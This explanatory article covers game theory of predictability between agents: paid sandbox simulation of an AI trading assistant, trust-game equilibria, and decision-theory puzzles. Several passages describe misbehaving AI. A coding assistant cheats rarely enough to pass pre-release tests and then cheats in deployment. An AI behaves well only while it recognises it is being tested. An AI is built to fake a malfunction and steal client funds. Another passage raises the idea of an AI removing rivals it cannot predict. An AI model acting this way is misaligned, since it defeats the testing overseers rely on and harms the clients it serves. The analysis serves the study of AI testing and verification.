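# Predictability between agents: when it pays to be forecastable, and when unpredictable rivals become targets

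## What does it mean for one agent to be predictable to another?

In game theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses between actions, such as a person, a firm, a state, or a trading program. One agent is predictable to another when the second can forecast well what the first will do. People rely on such forecasts constantly. They lend to friends who have always repaid, and they keep their distance from strangers whose next move they cannot guess. With software, an outsider can sometimes read the program or run a copy of it before dealing with it, which nobody can do with a person.

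*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) describes a client, Alice, who has $100,000 in a bank account that pays no interest. A company, Bobble, offers her an AI assistant to manage the money. If Bobble and its AI deal honestly, Alice and Bobble split a $50,000 profit. But Bobble may have instructed the AI to fake a malfunction and take all $150,000. Alice cannot tell, so she leaves her savings where they are, and each side forgoes $25,000. If Bobble shows her part of the AI's source code, she has a third option besides blind trust and refusal. She can pay a programmer $7,000 to run the AI in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and find out whether it would steal.

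The case is invented, but a similar service is now on sale. In June 2026 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase launched a service that lets assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude trade from a customer's account within limits the customer sets, according to The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026). Hindustan Times' *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds* reports that the US chief executive of Moomoo, a trading platform, told reporters that agents could execute about 20% of its volume by the end of the year. Boston 25 News' *What happens to your money* reviewed five platforms' disclosures and found that all five put the risk of investment decisions on the customer, who therefore bears the loss if an agent errs. One of the five, SoFi, lets customers test their trading rules against historical data before switching them on.

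### The game that Alice and Bobble play

A payoff is what an outcome is worth to an agent. The table shows the payoffs in Alice's case before anyone can test anything. They are in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first and Bobble's second. In game theory, "defects" means "cheats".

| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

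A best response is the action that gives an agent the highest payoff, given what the other agent does. If the AI, Bobble, is going to cooperate, Alice's best response is to trust it, because she gets 25 instead of 0. If it is going to defect, her best response is to walk out. Defecting is never worse for Bobble than cooperating. If Alice trusts it, it gets 150 by defecting and 25 by cooperating, and if she walks out, it gets nothing either way.

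A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no agent gains by changing its own alone. Trust met with cooperation is not an equilibrium, because Bobble would gain by switching to theft. Walking out on an AI that would defect is one, because Alice would lose 100 by switching to trust and Bobble would gain nothing by switching to honesty. Yet both would prefer the top left cell, so moving there would be a strict Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement leaves at least one party better off and none worse off, and a strict one, as the term is used here, leaves both better off.

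Bobble can't simply promise to behave, because once Alice has handed over the money, Bobble gains by breaking the promise. Bobble needs a commitment, which is a binding choice of a future action or policy, made so that others can rely on it. If Bobble could bind the AI to cooperate, and Alice could verify this, her best response would be to trust it. If she can't verify it, she faces the same payoff table as before, even if the AI is perfectly honest. The commitment therefore helps only if it lets Alice predict what the AI will do. Game theorists call this kind of situation a trust game, because one player can gain by relying on another who is tempted to cheat.

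Bobble could also give its AI a mixed strategy, which picks among actions at random with fixed probabilities. If the AI defects with probability p, Alice's expected payoff from trusting it is 25(1 − p) − 100p = 25 − 125p, which is positive only when p is below one in five. If she cares only about her expected payoff, she should hire an AI that robs one client in six but not one that robs one in four.

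Alice and Bobble can both gain, unlike players in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. Kovařík and colleagues use a number-guessing game as their example of a zero-sum game. Each player picks a whole number from 1 to N, and the guesser wins 1 from the other player if the numbers match and loses 1 if they don't. When N is 10 and both pick at random, the guesser matches one time in ten and loses 0.8 a round on average. A guesser who could forecast the other's number would win 1 every round. The difference, 1.8, is the value of information, which is how much an agent's expected payoff rises if it learns a fact before it acts. The other player would lose everything the guesser gained from the forecast, so they have every reason to stay unpredictable. In the table above, by contrast, a reliable forecast of cooperation would make money for both sides.

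### Actions, probabilities, policies and outcomes

So far "forecast" has covered predictions of a single action, the probabilities behind it, the agent's whole policy, and the outcome its actions bring about. An agent may be predictable in some of these respects but not others.

Predicting an agent can mean knowing its next action or knowing only the probabilities with which it chooses, and rock-paper-scissors shows the difference. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, imagine a robot that uses an internal random number generator to pick each throw with probability one third. An opponent who learns those probabilities knows the robot's strategy completely but gains nothing from it. An opponent who can also predict the random number generator knows the next throw and wins every time. Much of the literature is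 about predicting the exact action. *How to Exhibit More Predictable Behaviors* (2024), for instance, considers how an agent should choose its strategy when an observer tries to predict its next action or state at each step. If the AI's probabilities were fixed, Alice would need to know only whether its chance of cheating was above or below one in five. But a client who can learn only the probabilities gives the AI a reason to cheat just rarely enough to keep her business.

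A policy is an agent's rule for acting in each situation it may face, so forecasting a policy means forecasting what the agent will do in situations that have not yet come up. CliqueBot, a program described in *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, cooperates if and only if its opponent's source code matches its own byte for byte. After watching it defect against fifty different programs, an observer who doesn't know this rule will expect it to defect against the next opponent, and will be wrong if that opponent is another CliqueBot. Knowing the rule would let the observer predict correctly every time.

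Knowing an agent's instructions is a poor substitute for knowing its policy. Boston 25 News reports that the builder of a trading bot named Lobstar Wilde had told it to "make no mistakes". In February 2026 the bot was supposed to tip a stranger on the social network X a small sum, but it transferred everything it held, worth roughly $250,000 by its own estimate.

An outcome can be easy to forecast even when the actions leading to it are not. The standard example is from chess. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) supposes that a weak player tries to guess the moves of Garry Kasparov, and then those of a lesser grandmaster. The weak player can only pick the move that looks best to him, so in any given position he would make the same guess for both. Yet he believes that Kasparov is the better player, and he can test this belief because it predicts that Kasparov will probably win if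 the two play each other. The contrast is sharper when the player is stronger. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) point out in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* that a chess program with enormous computing power is harder to follow move by move, while the result of a game against it is close to certain.

You can know more about how a chess game will end than about the moves that lead there, even though the game consists only of its moves. The article *Vingean uncertainty*, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, illustrates this with a thought experiment about Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov in 1997. Suppose you assign probabilities to Deep Blue's next move at every turn, and a second program, RandomBlue, draws its moves at random from exactly those probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is always the same for both programs, but you should expect to lose to Deep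 Blue and to beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably found something you missed, whereas such a move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. Only a reasoner with unlimited computing power could avoid this gap between its beliefs about the moves and about the result, because it could trace every line of play from the move probabilities to the end of the game.

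Forecasting an outcome this way requires knowing the agent's goal and having some confidence in its competence. Yudkowsky's other example is a friend who drives a visitor to the airport through a strange city. The visitor can predict that they will arrive without being able to predict any of the turns, because the friend wants to get there, plans well enough and knows the streets. The agent doesn't need to be very intelligent, as one reader objected in a comment on the essay. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can forecast the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will come on.

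Alice, however, doesn't know the trading program's goal. She might find the trades of a brilliant program working for her just as hard to follow as those of a brilliant program working for Bobble. Competence makes the outcome more certain in both cases, but she loses her savings if the program works for Bobble.

### Predictable to whom?

Whether an agent is predictable depends on who is predicting it, and with what. People can easily forget this when arguing about advanced AI. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, gives a short proof that people cannot precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a superintelligence, a system smarter than any person, even if they know its goals. If a person could predict the system's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the system, which contradicts the definition.

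At best, this argument applies to a person predicting without outside help. If a weak chess player has a second copy of the program, with the same settings and random numbers, she can forecast every move by running it. She can then also play as well as the program, as the proof requires, but only because she has the copy. So the argument limits what an unaided mind can predict, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence would be unpredictable to another machine or to someone with the right access.

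Yampolskiy's suggested measure of unpredictability handles this better because it tracks how far a particular predictor's beliefs shift when the agent acts. His rule of thumb that surprise grows with the gap in intelligence between the two is shakier. The rock-paper-scissors robot has almost no intelligence, yet no forecaster can predict its moves without seeing its random numbers. Conversely, *Vingean uncertainty* allows that we may already know the best play in a very simple, closed domain. For example, a superhuman intelligence playing noughts and crosses would not surprise us.

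A predictor can have several levels of access to an agent. The easiest to obtain is a record of past behaviour, which predicts fairly well in familiar situations but poorly in new ones. A swindler who intends to cheat once, when the sum is large enough, has a spotless record until that day. Test runs can reveal more because the predictor chooses the situation. But Kovařík and colleagues have to assume that the AI either cannot tell that it is being tested or cannot act on that knowledge, and they warn that this may become difficult to ensure as agents grow more capable. SoFi's test on historical data is more limited, since it shows only how a customer's rules would have performed in past markets.

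An agent's source code could reveal its whole policy. Yampolskiy cites a theoretical obstacle, Rice's theorem, by which no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will show some given non-trivial behaviour. This rules out a universal checker but not a careful check of one program. Kovařík and colleagues raise a more practical worry, that the other party might share fake code or change the code after sharing it. An exact copy of an agent will reproduce its action when given the same inputs, unless the original uses randomness that the copy cannot reproduce. In that case, running the copy repeatedly gives only an estimate of the probability of each action.

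All of this takes money, time or computation, which together make up the simulation cost. The agent being examined can often raise or lower that cost. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues note that an adversary might obscure its design, whereas an agent that wants the other side's trust might make itself easier to understand or even subsidise the analysis.

A predictor is an agent that, before choosing its own action, forecasts what another agent will do. A simulator is a predictor that makes its forecast by running or analysing the other agent's program or a copy of it, and the other agent is called the simulated agent. Alice, for example, is a simulator when she tests Bobble's AI. Writers on language models use "simulator" differently, for the model itself, viewed as a producer of characters. *How are simulators and agents related* discusses models in that framing, but that sense of the word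 is not used in the game theory of prediction.

### Two claims about predictability

One claim is that being predictable can be worth a sacrifice. Bobble gives up some privacy by sharing code because Alice's ability to forecast the AI may bring in business it could not otherwise get. Kovařík and colleagues prove a general version of this claim. If lack of trust in the simulated agent is the only obstacle to cooperation, simulation makes possible an equilibrium that leaves both sides better off, provided it reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) makes a related case for programs that read each other, where each can make its cooperation depend on properties it has verified in the other's code. These theorems depend on the assumptions of their models, such as Kovařík and colleagues' assumption that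 the simulator is never wrong.

The other claim, that agents may try to remove others they cannot predict, has much less support. In the blog post *Simplifying the environment*, Sotala (2016) proposed that an AI with almost any goal would find it useful to make its surroundings simpler and so easier to predict. Other agents are part of those surroundings, and often the hardest part to predict. An agent could remove another that it cannot predict, but it could also inspect, influence or confine it, or accept the uncertainty and trade anyway. The fact that simpler surroundings are easier to handle does not show that an agent would choose removal.

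The two claims come from separate literatures, and connecting them is an inference. If an agent would attack a rival because it cannot predict the rival, then a rival that opens itself to prediction removes that reason, though others may remain. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, agents trade and cooperate only as long as this gains them more than taking the resources by force, and being easy to predict does not make a rival less worth robbing. Openness also does not help an agent with hostile plans. If Bobble had meant to steal the money, reading the code would have given Alice a stronger reason to walk out.

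## When does being simulated make both sides better off?

Alice can pay $7,000 to test Bobble's AI in a sandbox, but there is no equilibrium in which Bobble always ships an honest AI, Alice always tests it, and the two split the profit. If Bobble always ships an honest AI, Alice already knows what the test will show, and she can save $7,000 by skipping it. Once she skips it, Bobble gains by shipping one that steals.

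Kovařík and colleagues show that the game still has an equilibrium in which both sides profit, though both randomise. Bobble occasionally ships a thief, and Alice usually checks but sometimes goes ahead without doing so.

### The trust game with a paid test

The test adds one row to the payoff table. Amounts are again in thousands of dollars, with Alice's payoff listed first. If she simulates the AI and finds it honest, she trusts it and earns 25 minus the simulation's cost of 7. If she finds a thief, she walks out and loses only the 7.

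| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts blindly | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice simulates, then decides | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

A player will randomise between two actions only if both have the same average payoff, because otherwise the player would always take the better one. So Bobble must defect at a rate that leaves Alice indifferent between trusting blindly and simulating, and Alice must simulate at a rate that leaves Bobble indifferent between honesty and theft.

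Suppose the AI defects with probability d. Blind trust pays Alice 25 − 125d on average, and simulation pays her 25(1 − d) − 7, or 18 − 25d. The two are equal when d is 7%. Simulation changes the outcome only when the AI would defect, and then it saves her 100, so at a 7% defection rate it saves her 7 on average, which is the price of the test.

Suppose Alice simulates with probability s and otherwise trusts blindly. An honest AI earns Bobble 25 in either case. A dishonest one earns 150 if she trusts blindly and nothing if she simulates, so it earns 150(1 − s) on average. This equals 25 when 1 − s is 25/150, or 1/6. Alice therefore trusts blindly one time in six and simulates the other five.

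At these rates Alice expects 25 − 125 × 0.07 = 16.25, and Bobble expects 25. Both got nothing without the test, so this is a strict Pareto improvement. Alice still gets 8.75 less than the 25 she would get from an AI she could trust for free. About 5.83 of that goes to the programmer, and thieves cost her the rest. Half of what thieves cost her comes from deals she has to abandon, and half from the roughly one deal in 86 in which she trusts a thief without testing and loses both her savings and the profit she would have made.

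The randomness could also come from a market in which many companies sell such assistants and 7% of the companies are crooked. If Alice can't tell them apart, her calculation is the same. This reading is easier to believe than one in which Bobble decides at random whether to steal.

### What happens when the test gets cheaper?

If the test lowers Alice's payoff by c instead of 7, she is indifferent when 100d = c, so the defection rate d is c/100 and her expected payoff is 25 − 1.25c. Bobble's payoffs do not depend on c, so the simulation rate that keeps Bobble indifferent does not change.

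| Cost of the test | AI defects | Alice simulates | Alice expects | Bobble expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5/6 | 23.75 | 25 |
| 7 | 7% | 5/6 | 16.25 | 25 |
| 15 | 15% | 5/6 | 6.25 | 25 |
| 20 | 20% | 5/6 | 0 | 25 |

Cheaper tests make Bobble more honest in this equilibrium, because a lower defection rate is now enough to make testing worth Alice's while. Alice still tests at the same rate, because that rate has to balance Bobble's temptation to defect, which doesn't depend on what she pays her programmer.

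If the test costs 20, Alice gains nothing, and if it costs more, she does better to walk out. Bobble earns 25 at any cost below 20. It therefore has good reason to bring the cost below 20 but, as long as the two play this equilibrium, no reason to cut it further, because all the benefit would go to Alice.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. For any finite game, they divide the possible simulation costs into a finite number of ranges. Within each range, the game has equilibria in which the simulator's strategy stays the same as the cost changes, while the simulated agent's probability of choosing each action changes linearly with the cost.

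### How much is a forecast worth?

The limit of 20 comes from the value of information, which Kovařík and colleagues define for simulation with a formula. If the simulated agent takes action b with probability π(b), and u(a, b) is the simulator's payoff when she answers it with action a, then

VoI(π) = Σ_b π(b) · max_a u(a, b) − max_a Σ_b π(b) · u(a, b).

In the first term, she sees each action before responding and can always pick the best response, while in the second she has to pick one response for all of them. The definition leaves out the cost of simulation, so simulating is worth it only if the value of information at least equals that cost.

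With a free forecast, Alice would earn 25(1 − d), because she would trust every honest AI and walk away from every thief. Without one, she earns the larger of 25 − 125d and 0. The forecast is therefore worth 100d when the defection rate is below one in five, and 25(1 − d) above that. Its value peaks at 20 when the rate is exactly one in five, where she would otherwise be indifferent between trusting and leaving. If the test costs more than 20, it isn't worth buying at any defection rate.

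The information from a test has no value to Alice if she already knows that the AI is honest, or that it is a thief. When a simulator in equilibrium simulates only some of the time, the value of the information must equal the cost of getting it. If the value were lower, she would never simulate, and if it were higher, she always would. So as long as testing costs money, an agent that its customers keep testing cannot be perfectly reliable in equilibrium, because nobody would pay to test it if it were.

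### Which games does this extend to?

To see what Alice's gain depends on beyond these particular numbers, suppose Bobble could publicly bind its AI to one action, and Alice could see this for free before choosing her best response. Bobble would bind the AI to cooperate, Alice would trust it, and both would get 25. Game theorists call this outcome a pure-commitment equilibrium, where "pure" means that the commitment is to a single action rather than a random mixture of actions.

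Kovařík and colleagues call a game a generalised trust game if every pure-commitment equilibrium in which the simulated agent commits is strictly better for both players than every Nash equilibrium of the original game. Alice's game qualifies because both players get 25 instead of 0. The number-guessing game is zero-sum, so it doesn't qualify, since no outcome can be better for both players than another.

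The prisoner's dilemma doesn't qualify either. In that game, each of two players gains by cheating whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual cheating. So a forecast is of no use to the simulator, who will cheat even a player that has bound itself to cooperate. One-sided simulation removes the simulator's doubts about the other agent, but not her own temptation to cheat. Removing that temptation probably requires each player to predict the other, as the programs that simulate each other do in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025).

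For generalised trust games, Kovařík and colleagues prove that if simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount, some equilibrium with simulation is strictly better for both players than any equilibrium of the game without it. Their one technical condition is that if the simulator has several equally good responses to an action, the simulated agent must not care which one she picks.

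The proof follows the same steps as Alice's case. Start from the commitment outcome, in which the simulated agent cooperates and the simulator responds with trust. This outcome can't be an equilibrium of the original game, because by definition it is better than all of those. Since the simulator is already giving her best response, it must be the simulated agent who could gain by deviating. Now let the simulated agent deviate just often enough to make the value of information equal to the cost, and let the simulator simulate just often enough to cancel the temptation. The rate she needs is

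gain / (gain + loss),

where the gain is what the deviation adds if the simulator doesn't look, and the loss is what it costs the simulated agent if she does. For Bobble the gain from theft is 150 − 25 = 125 and the loss is 25 − 0 = 25, which gives 125/150, or five in six. If there are several ways to cheat, the rate has to deter the one with the best ratio of gain to loss.

As the cost of simulation falls towards zero, the rate of deviation does too, and the payoffs approach those of the commitment outcome. That outcome is strictly better for both sides, so both benefit once the cost is low enough.

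Economists had reached a more pessimistic view of paid observation before anyone applied it to AI. In *The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs*, Vardy (2004) studied the same setting, in which a leader moves first and a follower can pay to see the move. He found that if neither player randomises, the leader gains nothing from being able to commit, however small the fee. The follower already knows what the leader will do in equilibrium, so she doesn't pay to look, and the leader can then cheat without her noticing. The same reasoning rules out an always-honest Bobble.

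Morgan and Vardy (2013) extended this pessimistic result to many standard games, including models of firms that compete on quantity or price. With a small observation cost, equilibrium payoffs in these games are the same as if the follower could not observe the leader at all. This does not contradict the result for trust games, which covers different games. In Alice's game, the mixed equilibrium gives Bobble 25, as much as a commitment that Alice could observe for free.

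Morgan and Vardy also found that commitment regains its value if the players are less than perfectly rational. This is probably because a leader who sometimes makes mistakes gives the follower a reason to check the leader's move. Similarly, customers may want to test an AI for honest mistakes even if they trust the company behind it.

### Why does the equilibrium without trust survive?

Alice may not use a test even when one is available. If Bobble always supplies an AI that steals and Alice always leaves without testing it, neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Testing would cost Alice 7, and she would learn nothing new. Supplying an honest AI would earn Bobble nothing, because Alice would leave before finding out. This remains an equilibrium even if the test is free.

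Some weaker forms of distrust don't survive once Alice can test the AI. In the original game, she walks out in equilibrium whenever the AI defects at least 20% of the time, so a company that was honest in half of all cases would still get no business. Kovařík and colleagues prove that an old equilibrium survives exactly when the simulation cost is at least as large as the value of information in it. If a test costs 7 and d is the defection rate, this requires 25(1 − d) ≤ 7, or a defection rate of at least 72%. If Alice believed that half of all AIs were honest, a test would be worth 12.5 to her, so she would pay the 7. If a test cost 1, she would stay away only if the defection rate were at least 96%.

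The theorem guarantees that a good equilibrium exists, but not that the players will reach it. A market in which everyone assumes the worst may stay in a bad equilibrium.

In theory, if Bobble paid Alice to simulate, she would always do it, a thief would never earn anything, and Bobble would ship an honest AI. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues doubt that this would work in practice because, however simple Bobble makes the test, a client paid to run it gains by putting in less than full effort and keeping part of the payment.

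### What if the test reveals only the odds?

Alice's programmer finds out exactly what the AI will do. But if the AI uses random numbers that nobody else can predict, as the rock-paper-scissors robot may, even the best possible test shows only how likely it is to steal. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues regard this as arguably the more realistic case and show that it changes the result completely.

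In one example, Alice deals with a robot that acts for Bob. If she lends $100,000 and the robot cooperates, she and Bob split a $40,000 profit. If the robot defects, it keeps her money.

| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Simulation lowers the simulator's payoff by 2. If simulation revealed the robot's exact action, the method used for Bobble would give a 2% defection rate and an 80% simulation rate. Alice's expected payoff would be 17.6 and Bob's would be 20.

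Now suppose that simulation reveals only the probability q that the robot cooperates. If Alice then trusts the robot, her expected payoff is 20q − 100(1 − q) = 120q − 100, and Bob's is 20q + 100(1 − q) = 100 − 80q.

Bob starts with a robot that always cooperates, which earns him 20. He then considers one that cooperates 99% of the time. Alice would see the 1% risk and trust the robot anyway, because she still expects 18.8. Bob would earn 20.8 on average. He has the same incentive to make the robot defect more often, since each further percentage point of defection adds 0.8 to his payoff and takes 1.2 from Alice's.

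At a cooperation rate of 85% Alice expects 2 from trusting the robot, just enough to cover the test. Bob can go lower still, because by the time she decides, the cost of the test is gone whatever she does. She will trust the robot as long as trust itself doesn't lose money. The slide ends at 100/120, or 83.3%, where she expects exactly nothing from the deal and Bob expects 33.3. (The model assumes that when two responses are equally good for Alice, she picks the one Bob prefers.)

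But now the test lowers her payoff by 2 and can never make up for that loss, so she stops using it. She can then only trust blindly or walk out. If she trusted blindly, she would face a robot that always steals, so she walks out, and both are back at zero.

An exact test lets Alice turn down the thefts and keep the honest deals. When she knows only the odds, she has to accept or reject the gamble as a whole, and Bob can design one that is barely worth accepting.

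### Would a pass mark stop the slide?

The argument relies on Alice always choosing what is best for her once she has seen the result. She can't credibly threaten to turn away a 99% robot, because turning it away would leave her 18.8 worse off. Kovařík and colleagues make the same assumption in their first paper, where they acknowledge that it limits how widely the results apply and suggest going beyond it in future work.

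Suppose Alice could bind herself to refuse any robot that she finds cooperating less than 99% of the time. Bob would then gain nothing by making his robots cooperate slightly less often than that. He could still send a robot that always steals, hoping Alice will trust it without simulating it, so both sides would go back to randomising. In the resulting equilibrium, 98% of Bob's robots cooperate exactly 99% of the time and 2% always steal, while Alice simulates about 79% of the time. Alice's expected payoff is 16.4 and Bob's is 20.8, close to what exact prediction would give them. A lone customer may struggle to make such a threat believable, but a large buyer or a regulator that tests many robots against a published standard might manage it.

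Most testers watch only a limited number of runs and never learn the exact odds that an agent will act a certain way. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) models a company that applies a fixed rule of this kind to a coding assistant. The company runs the assistant on 1,000 tests and releases it for 10,000 tasks only if it never cheats. If the assistant cannot tell tests from real tasks, and honest work is worth no more to it than staying unreleased, its best plan is to cheat on about one task in 1,000. It then has a 37% chance of passing every test, and if it passes, it cheats about ten times in real use.

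The result no longer holds if the assistant can recognise a test, because it can then behave well only until it is released. According to *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026), the assistant must also have no memory of whether it has already been simulated.

### How does partial trust help?

Even without a binding pass mark, Alice may be able to stop the slide if she has a better fallback than walking out. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues give her the option of trusting the robot only partially. For instance, she could secretly register her business in a place with higher taxes but safer banks, which halves the profit but makes the money much harder to steal.

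| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| Full trust | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| Partial trust | 10, 10 | −25, 25 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Partial trust pays Alice 10q − 25(1 − q), which is 35q − 25. Full trust still pays her 120q − 100. The two are equal when 85q = 75, so she prefers full trust only if the robot cooperates more than 75/85 of the time, or 88.2%. (The paper gives 88.3%.)

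Bob does best by cooperating 88.2% of the time, the lowest rate at which Alice still trusts him fully. This earns him 29.4. If he goes any lower, Alice switches to partial trust and his payoff drops to about 11.8. Lowering the rate further would raise his payoff again, but only to 14.3, because Alice walks out once the rate falls below 25/35, or 71.4%.

At 88.2% Alice expects 5.9 from the deal, so she could pay for a test and still gain. But if Bob sent the same 88.2% robot every time, she would already know the odds and learn nothing from the test. This is why every equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium when simulation reveals only the odds, whatever it costs. Simulation is worth buying only if Bob varies the robots themselves, so that Alice doesn't know which kind she is facing.

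In the new equilibrium, Bob usually sends the 88.2% robot and sometimes sends one that always steals. Alice sometimes simulates the robot, then gives full trust or walks out depending on the result. Otherwise, she gives partial trust without simulating. Simulation saves her 25 whenever the robot always steals, so if the test costs 2, she is indifferent between simulating and not when 2/25 of the robots, or 8%, are of that kind. For Bob to be indifferent between the two kinds of robot, Alice has to simulate about 31% of the time. Alice's expected payoff is then about 3.4 and Bob's is about 17.2.

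Both are better off than with no deal, but worse off than under exact prediction, where they would have had 17.6 and 20. Alice bears most of the loss. Counting both kinds of robot, Bob's side now cheats in nearly 19% of cases, compared with 2% under exact prediction. Alice's profit also disappears once a test costs more than about 4.8, a lower limit than under exact prediction.

A halfway option helps only if it cuts Alice's possible loss by a larger proportion than it cuts her profit. Lending half the money would not help, because she would stand to gain 10 and lose 50, and that gamble stops being worth taking at the same 83.3% as the full loan. Partial trust in the example meets the condition because it offers a gain of 10 against a loss of 25, a ratio of 0.4, while full trust offers 20 against 100, a ratio of 0.2.

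Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues prove the general version for games with any number of levels of trust, where more trust means more profit for both sides but also more exposure for Alice. Suppose some lower level has a better ratio of profit to exposure than full trust, and Bob's profit from being honest under full trust is high enough compared with the other payoffs. Then, if simulating the odds of Bob's actions takes little from Alice's payoff, the game has an equilibrium that is better for both than any equilibrium without simulation.

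The robot must also be unable to tell whether Alice trusts it partially or fully. If it could tell, Bob would program it to steal every time under partial trust and to cooperate 83.3% of the time under full trust. Alice would then be certain to lose 25 under partial trust. Her only fallback would be to walk out, and the slide would resume.

Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues prove that simulating the odds can never create an equilibrium better for both sides if the simulated agent sees the simulator's move before it acts. They assume only that the agent never picks a response when another would be better for both. Such an agent can respond as harshly as possible to every move except the one it wants. It can then reduce the simulator's payoff for that move to what she could have guaranteed herself anyway, so she has no reason to pay for a simulation. The result covers the simple trust game, because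 the robot's choice matters only once Alice has handed over the money.

### When the players must also agree on what to do

Simulating the odds can also help when the two sides have to coordinate before trust comes up. In another example from the same paper, Alice and Bob can go into one of two ventures, but only if both pick the same one. If they pick different ones, both get 0, and either can stay out for a sure payoff of 1. In both ventures, each gets 20 if Bob deals honestly, but if he cheats, he gets 40 and Alice loses 99. If Alice pulls out after joining, Bob loses 99, and she gets 10 in the first venture or 9 in the second.

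Without simulation, the only equilibrium is for both to stay out. If they joined a venture, Bob's robot would cheat, so Alice would pull out and Bob would lose 99.

With simulation, Bob can still lower the robot's chance of cooperating until Alice gets no more from trusting than from pulling out. In the first venture, that point is 109/119, or 91.6%. But pulling out there gives her 10, far more than the 1 she would get by staying at home. She can also now use the test to learn which venture the robot is heading for.

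If simulation costs 1, there is an equilibrium in which Bob sends eight out of every nine robots to the first venture and the rest to the second venture, which is slightly better for him. Alice simulates more than 99% of the time. Her expected payoff is about 8.9, and Bob's is about 21.7.

The general theorem requires that no venture be best for both players, and that Bob do badly enough when Alice pulls out. The first condition keeps the test valuable, because if both players preferred the same venture, Bob would have no reason to vary his choice and Alice would have nothing to find out.

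Simulation helps less when coordination is the only problem. Suppose Alice and Bob want to meet in Paris and have to pick the same café. If both choose at random, they will often miss each other. Simulation improves on that, but it can't make both of them better off than they would be if they agreed on a café.

### Is there a general test for when simulation helps?

For games outside these classes, there is probably no quick and general way to tell whether simulation helps. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether simulating the odds adds an equilibrium better than all the old ones. A fast method for any NP-hard problem would also solve a huge family of problems for which nobody has found a fast method, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The result holds whether "better" means better for both players, for one of them, for their combined payoff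 or for whichever player is worse off. Small games like Alice's are still easy to solve by hand.

Exact simulation is just as hard to assess in general, but the difficulty comes from games in which some payoffs happen to be equal. If there are no such ties and simulation takes few resources, the time needed to find every equilibrium grows only in proportion to the size of the payoff table. Anyone who wants to let others simulate an agent exactly could therefore usually work out beforehand whether it would help.

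Outside trust games, simulation can benefit one side at the other's expense or leave both worse off. Simulating also carries a deduction from the simulator's payoff, and the smallest deduction isn't always best. Kovařík and colleagues construct a game that is unfair to the simulator if she never simulates and to the other player if she always does. Either can refuse to play, so they play only if the deduction is large enough that she doesn't always simulate and small enough that she sometimes does.

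## Which agents gain from being predicted, and can they make themselves predictable?

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man whose car breaks down at midnight in the desert. He offers the only other driver nearby a large reward for taking him home, but can't pay until they get there. He always does what is best for himself, and he can't lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice gives him away. He knows he won't pay once he is home, because by then paying would only cost him money. The driver can see this and leaves him in the desert.

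Philosophers call this case Parfit's hitchhiker. The man is easy to predict, which hurts him because the driver correctly predicts that he will cheat. An equally predictable man who would keep his promise would get the ride. In cases like this, an agent gains from being predictable only if it will still do its part after getting what it wanted. An agent that reconsiders at every step, and always picks whatever is best for it from then on, won't do its part.

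Honesty benefits the passenger even if the driver judges character only slightly better than chance. Suppose the rescue is worth $1,000,000 to the passenger, the reward is $1,000, and the driver judges both honest and dishonest passengers correctly with probability x. A passenger who would pay gains $999,000x on average, and one who would not pay gains $1,000,000(1 − x). The honest passenger does better when x is above about 50.03%.

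David Hume described the underlying problem long before Parfit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes his example of two farmers whose corn ripens on successive days. Both would gain by helping each other, but whoever gets help first has no selfish reason to return it the next day. The other farmer knows this and doesn't help, so both lose their harvests.

### What should the hitchhiker do once he is home?

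Suppose that the driver takes the man home after all. Decision theorists disagree about whether he should now pay.

Under causal decision theory, an agent picks the action with the best effects. Paying cannot cause a rescue that has already happened, so the man keeps his $1,000. Under evidential decision theory, an agent picks the action with the highest expected payoff given that it takes that action, even if the action is only a sign of a good outcome and not its cause. But the man already knows he is safe, so paying would not be evidence of anything better, and he keeps the money here too.

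Under policy-based theories, such as updateless decision theory and functional decision theory, the agent follows the policy that does best overall, including its effect on anyone who forecasts the agent's behaviour. The man pays, because people with a policy of paying get home.

Causal and evidential decision theory lead to different choices in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take only a closed box, or both that box and an open one that holds $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it forecast that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. A causal reasoner takes both boxes, because the choice can't change what is in them. An evidential reasoner takes only the closed box, because people who do so nearly always find it full.

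| | Newcomb's problem | Parfit's hitchhiker, once home |
|---|---|---|
| Causal decision theory | Takes both boxes | Keeps the money |
| Evidential decision theory | Takes the closed box | Keeps the money |
| Policy-based theories | Takes the closed box | Pays |

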